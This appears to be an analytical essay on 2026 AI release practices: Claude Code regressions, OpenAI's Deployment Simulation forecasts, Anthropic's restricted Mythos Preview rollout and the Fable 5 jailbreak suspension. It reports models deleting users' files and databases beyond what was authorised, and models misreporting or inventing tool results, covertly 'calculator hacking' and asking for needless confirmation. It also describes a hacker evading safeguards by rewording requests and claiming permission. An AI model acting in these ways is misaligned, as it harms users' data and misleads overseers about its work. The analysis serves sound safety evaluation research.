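Anthropic introduced fixes in September and promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. But in March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that one cause was a bug in a change made on 26 March. The change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

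The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An experiment that only staff had and an unrelated display change made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public, because staff can only find faults in the version they use.

Another change, on 16 April, added an instruction for Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Such small drops are hard to detect. If a model solves 60% of coding tasks and a change lowers this to 57%, a developer would need about 4,200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula for comparing two error rates. Running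 both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

### How Deployment Simulation works

A live stage can only reveal a failure by letting it happen to somebody. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which looks for failures by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

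1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Use an automated audit to search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have another model check every answer for each known kind.
5. Use the share of bad answers as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

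If 20 of 200,000 replayed answers contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful influence on the user, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

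The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised set, so the researchers made these forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not all of them before the release.

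### How accurate the forecasts were

Each error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 or 40 is off by a factor of two if the true rate is 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, but rare errors were around tenfold. The worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers.

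| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

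The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that made-up facts and calculator hacking would become much less common, but both became more common. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search for information.

A developer could also forecast that no behaviour's rate will change. Deployment Simulation beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average by the measure that Williams and colleagues had registered. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the forecast for eight of 11. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor for all of them. Also, nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

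The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, while the usual test predicted only seven. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed the test, so its scores could not predict any change.

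To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This splits the total error in two:

forecast / actual rate = (rate when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations / rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

GPT-5.4 writes the answers in both replays, so the first ratio measures the forecast error caused by people asking the new model different things. The second measures how much the replay differs from the real service. The second ratio accounted for most of the large errors, and with a perfectly realistic replay the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and the real service's, which OpenAI has since corrected.

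OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5, but a 40% rise in sexual content. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was only a factor of 1.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). However, OpenAI had changed the method so much since the previous release that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, and being able to check forecasts is one of the method's main attractions.

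### Rare failures and new ones

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model answered a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur about 5,000 times a day.

New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than this for an audit to find them, because one odd answer doesn't make a recognisable pattern. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will recognise any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing even one of up to ten new behaviours, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In 700,000 conversations, the audit should therefore find new behaviours that occur at least once in 35,000 answers, if ten appearances are enough to recognise them.

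Little evidence supports that assumption. Calculator hacking was the only important new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in these releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed only afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it in time. Finding one fairly common behaviour in retrospect is weak evidence that the audit would recognise the next one.

### Can a replay replace a small live release?

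A replay can find much of the misbehaviour that a small live stage would, without harming anyone, if the misbehaviour is fairly common and visible in a single answer. Models are also less able to tell that they are being evaluated in a replay than in an ordinary test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as evaluations.

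But a replay can't show how users react, because it stops after one answer. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating longer conversations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, Bing Chat's failures built up over many exchanges, and a search engine's old queries would not have contained anything like those exchanges. Old conversations also come from people who were using the old model, so replaying them could not have shown how spammers would use GPT-3, which had no comparable predecessor.

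Replaying old conversations might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, since they give a model many chances to flatter, but only if OpenAI had looked for it. A replay would probably have missed Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the servers rather than the models, unless Anthropic had run it on the same servers.

OpenAI's samples also leave out business customers on its Enterprise plan, developers who use its programming interface, and conversations with attached files. OpenAI relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception. Such deception may become more difficult to detect, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

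Replaying the work of agents, which run programs and edit files, is harder still, because an unreleased agent on a live system could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the result of each action. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

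Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. Predictions from 100,000 public WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI found that the predictions were worst for technical work and for agents, where use has changed most since those conversations took place.

### Failures nobody saw and failures somebody overruled

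Developers sometimes release a model despite finding a problem beforehand. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding work, although it still did so rarely. OpenAI had already given this warning during a preview for selected users. In one example, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so without asking, it stopped the programs running on three others and removed working files.

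Within days of GPT-5.6's general release in July 2026, users reported that the model had deleted their files and whole databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one developer, Joey Kudish, said the model had completed his task correctly and then begun a clean-up he had not requested. He recovered his files from backups.

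Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool, wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that in most cases, users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections, and the model had deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

OpenAI had seen the general tendency and judged it rare enough to accept, though it had not foreseen this particular mistake. That may have been reasonable, given how many people found the model useful. The early finding seems to have helped with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, more than with Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misbehaviour.

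Anthropic made a similar judgement with Claude Code in March 2026, when it made the model reason less by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers, and it wrongly expected users to prefer the speed. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

A larger or more varied release stage can help catch failures that nobody has seen, such as Claude's faults in 2025, if somebody also measures the right thing. It helps much less when the developer already knows about the problem and has decided to release anyway. GPT-4o was an intermediate case because testers noticed that something was wrong but could not say what. A longer test with the same measures would have given OpenAI more good ratings to weigh against the testers' doubts.

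An overruled warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Testers probably have vague doubts about many releases that turn out well. According to Meta's figures for its largest services, at least nine in ten of the warnings about service health that people overruled were false alarms or pointed to problems that nobody later corrected. OpenAI has not published similar figures for its testers. Developers could learn how much weight to give testers' doubts by recording them before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

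## Did restricting the strongest hacking models in 2026 buy useful time?

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Companies usually stage a release because they suspect that the product has faults, but Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This is the largest test so far of whether an AI developer can give defenders a useful head start.

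### Who got Mythos Preview, and why

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it offered access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

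Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. If somebody released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

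Anthropic limited this level of ability to approved organisations for about two months, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and a US government directive soon temporarily suspended access to Fable 5.

The access limit failed on the first day, when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. The model ran on servers that Anthropic could control, so it could cut off intruders. Adding partners helps more defenders, but it also makes a leak more likely because each partner is another possible way in.

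### How much better the model was

Some security experts thought the alarm was exaggerated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought nobody knew enough about its effects in practice to justify the reaction (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026).

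The tests support Anthropic on one of the two skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws.

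It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But they were spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

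This difference affects whether a restriction hinders attackers or defenders more. Attackers have to exploit a flaw, while defenders mainly have to find and repair it. If older public models were already good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos Preview hindered attackers more than defenders.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms checked many of the results by reproducing each flaw and judging how serious it was. By 22 May, Anthropic had these figures:

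| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, so the delays came mainly from checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than from false alarms. People had checked only 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Maintainers had patched 14% of the estimated 530 serious flaws they knew about, which include some that Anthropic reported unchecked at maintainers' request.

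Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

Companies that controlled their own code could act much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, though Anthropic did not report the total number fixed.

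The record for open-source software now covers nearly seven months. The May figures in this table include flaws of every severity and come from the report above and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
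|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled but was still small. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May, three in five of those early flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share patched may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes and some of the early reports were duplicates. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not show how many do.

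Checking remained slow, too. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 checked reports had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the same check. In October, it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

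This moved some of the work from Anthropic to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and nine still awaited a decision. The outside firms confirmed a much larger share, 94%, but new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, and the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer decides it is not worth fixing.

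Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives the harshest assessment of the project in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes and compares them with all 37,966 suspected flaws. That comparison is unfair because the total includes flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. His count comes from Anthropic's public ledger. It is probably lower than the dashboard's 629 because the ledger withholds details until a disclosure period ends.

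Garrity also points to a jump in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice, so the jump reflects poor record-keeping.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. But it could equally mean that secrecy and patches kept attackers from using the flaws, which was the purpose of the project.

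### What a head start requires

Daniel Commey, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out when early access for defenders counts as a head start. The defenders must have protection in place before attackers get a substitute for the model, and also before the developer releases it to everyone. The probability of this is

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the yearly rate at which capable attackers get a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model, and t is the time until public release. The average wait is 1/m years for defenders and 1/s years for attackers.

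The first part of the formula, m / (m + s), is the chance that the defenders finish first if there is no deadline. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release. Commey assumes that neither side becomes more or less likely to finish as time passes. The winner then doesn't depend on when the race ends, so the two chances can be multiplied.

The paper's illustrative rates are m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A two-month restriction has a probability of about 0.32 of creating a head start. In a less favourable example, m is 0.5 and s is 4, and even a full year's restriction has a probability of only 0.11. A longer restriction would hardly help, because the probability can never exceed 0.5 / 4.5, or one in nine.

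Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. The model also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, such as the one on the first day of Mythos Preview, and protections that turn out not to work. It treats the defenders as a single group that is either protected or not, but Mozilla had patched hundreds of flaws while many volunteers had patched none.

Even so, the formula helps to show that, over two months, a developer gains much more by helping defenders to patch than by slowing down attackers. If attackers could never get a substitute, the probability would rise only from 0.32 to 0.34, because the defenders would still run out of time. Doubling the defenders' speed would instead raise it to 0.53, and doubling the length of the restriction would raise it to 0.50.

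Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on m for open-source software. If about 39% of the flaws reported by 22 May had patches by 2 November, the patching rate was about 1.1 a year. That is less than half the rate in Commey's example, and it leaves out the time to find the flaws, report them and install the patches. With m at 1.1, the probability for a two-month restriction is only about 0.16.

### How long attackers had to wait

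The head start may have continued after the public release in June. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so attackers had to get round its safeguards to use its full ability. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If the safeguards on hosted models had held, the head start could therefore have lasted until an open-weight model reached the same level.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open models trailed closed ones in July. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. It trailed by almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

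Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap in October. The next version, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

These gaps were between models of different ages, so they could only suggest when an open model would match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump of April 2026, but one now has. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview.

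Attackers who depended on open weights therefore waited at most about seven months, and possibly closer to five. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by early September, had already crossed the threshold. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months. By either estimate, an open model reached this level less than six months after that prediction.

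Defenders are much more likely to have protection in place after seven months than after two. If attackers get a substitute at a known date, the chance that defenders have deployed protection by then is 1 − e^(−mt), where m is the monthly deployment rate and t is the number of months. For seven months, this chance is 0.77 with Commey's deployment rate and 0.48 with the rough rate for open-source patches. For two months, it is 0.34 and 0.17 respectively. The value of the restriction therefore depended heavily on how well the safeguards worked after the public release.

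Safeguards on older models had worked badly against one persistent attacker. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests as violations. Each time, he reworded the request and claimed to have permission for the work. A security tester with real permission might type much the same words, so a developer cannot easily block the attacker without also blocking the tester.

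### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI restricted less, releasing GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and reserving only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, for approved users. Many defenders could therefore use a strong model immediately, and OpenAI had to vet only those who wanted GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June, it started Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

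People disagree about how close OpenAI's models came to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. If so, OpenAI had an equivalent model within about a month, and the head start depended on its restrictions as well as Anthropic's.

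Epoch AI puts the ordinary GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the two had looked equal because some testers compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Other testers used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the public release of GPT-5.5. This shows that a developer could release a model with a large jump in hacking ability without breaking the internet. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was several months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its release could not show what would happen if attackers had an equally capable model without them.

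### The attacks in autumn 2026

Disclosures of critical software flaws surged in October 2026, and reports of hacks also increased, according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Some people called the month Black October, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

This rise in attacks does not show whether the restriction helped. If the head start was real, attacks should have increased when it ended, which was about when open models caught up, but they would probably have increased even if the restriction had achieved nothing. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been if Mythos Preview had been public since April.

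Even if Glasswing partners had repaired every hidden flaw they were looking for, they would have remained open to other kinds of attack, such as one using a stolen password. The head start could therefore have worked well against attacks that exploit hidden flaws while another kind became more common.

A few weeks before the surge, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without causing much visible harm. At the end of October, he largely stood by this view, but he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

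Even if GLM-5.3 had caused no harm, that would have been weak evidence of what would have happened in April. By the time its weights were public, defenders had been patching for about five months, some of them with Mythos Preview. A lack of harm in September could mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that the head start had prevented the harm.

Open models have also made slow patching riskier. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they ship the new version, and attackers who read that code can learn where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Lambert writes that one of these attacks could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website.

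Defenders still had a large backlog when their head start ended. On 2 November, about 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch, although many of those reports were unchecked and some were surely wrong. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public the same month. Attackers can now search the same public code with that model, though they don't have Anthropic's list.

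### Did the restriction mainly delay defenders?

Critics of the restriction argue that it kept the model from far more defenders than attackers. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. At most, about one in a thousand of them had the model. A hostile government might steal a model or build its own, which a hospital or a volunteer programmer cannot do.

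Commey's model quantifies this argument. In his example, capable attackers get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, 39% of the attackers would still be without one, compared with 50% of the defenders. An immediate release would therefore have helped defenders more than attackers, provided both could use the model equally well. After only two months, the figures are 85% and 89%, so a restriction that short delays both groups almost equally.

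Uren goes further and thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from attackers cannot succeed. Ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, as the break-ins at 14 companies showed. He wants governments to put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards, and more into securing government and company systems. His argument is strongest for the long run, since open models do catch up, but it does not show that a delay of five to seven months is useless to a company that can patch its software in that time.

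The best evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic's customers. In three weeks in spring 2026, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a scanning tool running on the public model Claude Opus 4.7. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies owned the code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. Thousands of similar companies could probably have fixed more flaws, or more serious ones, with access to Mythos Preview.

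But one could reply, based on the same figure, that the companies patched all these flaws without Mythos Preview. Defenders outside Project Glasswing already had public models that were good at finding flaws. They mainly lacked the new model's skill at writing exploits. That skill helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first, but it helps attackers more because their aim is to exploit the flaw.

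Wider access would also have done little for open-source projects, which were short of people to check reports and write patches. Some maintainers were already asking for fewer reports. If thousands more people had scanned these projects with Mythos Preview, they would have found many of the same flaws and reported them to the same volunteers.

There were also many attackers who had no other way to get such a model. Commey treats these opportunistic attackers separately from governments and organised criminals, because a restriction can stop them almost completely while a release gives them the full benefit. He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. Permanent control did best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic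 misuse, and in 38% of cases in the quarter with the most. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions chosen, so they are not probabilities.

The restriction probably gave useful time to companies such as Mozilla, which found hundreds of flaws and could repair them on its own. It gave much less to open-source projects, which got more reports than they could handle. The companies left out also lost something, but most of them could still use a good public model in place of the better restricted one.

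In August, Anthropic found a way to reduce that loss by letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly. It also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports. Defenders mostly need a list of flaws in their own software, and such a service can provide one without letting customers ask for attacks on other people's software. If Anthropic had been able to offer this in April, many more companies could have used the four months before August to look for flaws.

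## Which failures does limited access fail to reveal?

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing wanted to repair software. They had little reason to trick the model into doing something it would normally refuse, and they would have risked losing access by trying. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards will withstand people who want to break them.

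Vetted users may not have the same safeguards as the public. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. The partners' experience could teach Anthropic about the model's capabilities, but it hardly tested Fable 5's safeguards.

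A developer can partly fill this gap by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. i-SCOOP reports, though, that AISI made early progress towards one in a brief first test.

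The public can easily exceed even thousands of hours of testing. If a model has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to get round its safeguards, that adds up to 10,000 hours. Users will also try things that no tester thought of. Angell and colleagues found that a single rewording can be enough to get a harmful answer that a model would otherwise almost never give.

Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, so it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for dangerous cybersecurity work and send suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them and still unlock only those requests. At least 95% of early sessions never triggered the weaker model, according to SecurityWeek.

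### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

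The government has explained its concern only in general terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the danger. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

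Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

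Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and it invited outside researchers to report further jailbreaks.

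### How serious was the bypass?

When the suspension ended, AI companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor would score each jailbreak on four points:

- capability gain, or how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it helps with
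- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and how few attempts an attacker needs
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth. The other two scores would then matter little, because an attacker gains almost nothing from an easy way to get what older models already offer.

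This evidence is stronger for the results Amazon reported than for the technique itself. Researchers who want to prove a bypass works may try it on easy flaws, and success on those doesn't show that it would fail on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is the source for nearly all of this, and it had a strong commercial interest in getting the model back online.

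The government could reasonably have argued that a bypass found within days of release might be the first of many, and that a pause would give experts time to check. The FDA does much the same when it puts a drug trial on hold. The argument would have been stronger if the government had told Anthropic what to fix. The suspension also left attackers free to use the other models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

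Anthropic objected that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, almost nobody could release a new one. This is probably right, since no developer is known to have built a model that resists every jailbreak. The objection is a good reason to set a threshold for recalls, such as a minimum score on the proposed scale, but not to reject recalls in general. A scale that developers write themselves also needs somebody independent to apply it.

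On the published evidence, the bypass that the red-teamers missed was a minor finding. They had mainly been looking for a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon technique was not one. Structured access was useful here because Anthropic could withdraw the model and return it with a new classifier, neither of which would have been possible with open weights. But the response was clumsy, because everyone lost access to the model for more than two weeks, including partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

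The new classifier does not show how many other bypasses remain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about unknown ones. Fable 5 has other defences, including monitoring for patterns of misuse, but well-behaved partners would not test those either, even with more time. Developers need early testers with a reason to attack the safeguards and access to the same version the public will get.

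### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms from chatbots may develop too slowly for an early release stage to reveal, like the delayed side effects that drug trials miss. Emotional reliance may be one example, where somebody comes to depend on a chatbot and neglects their relationships with other people. A single conversation may seem kind and helpful, and any harm would develop over months of use.

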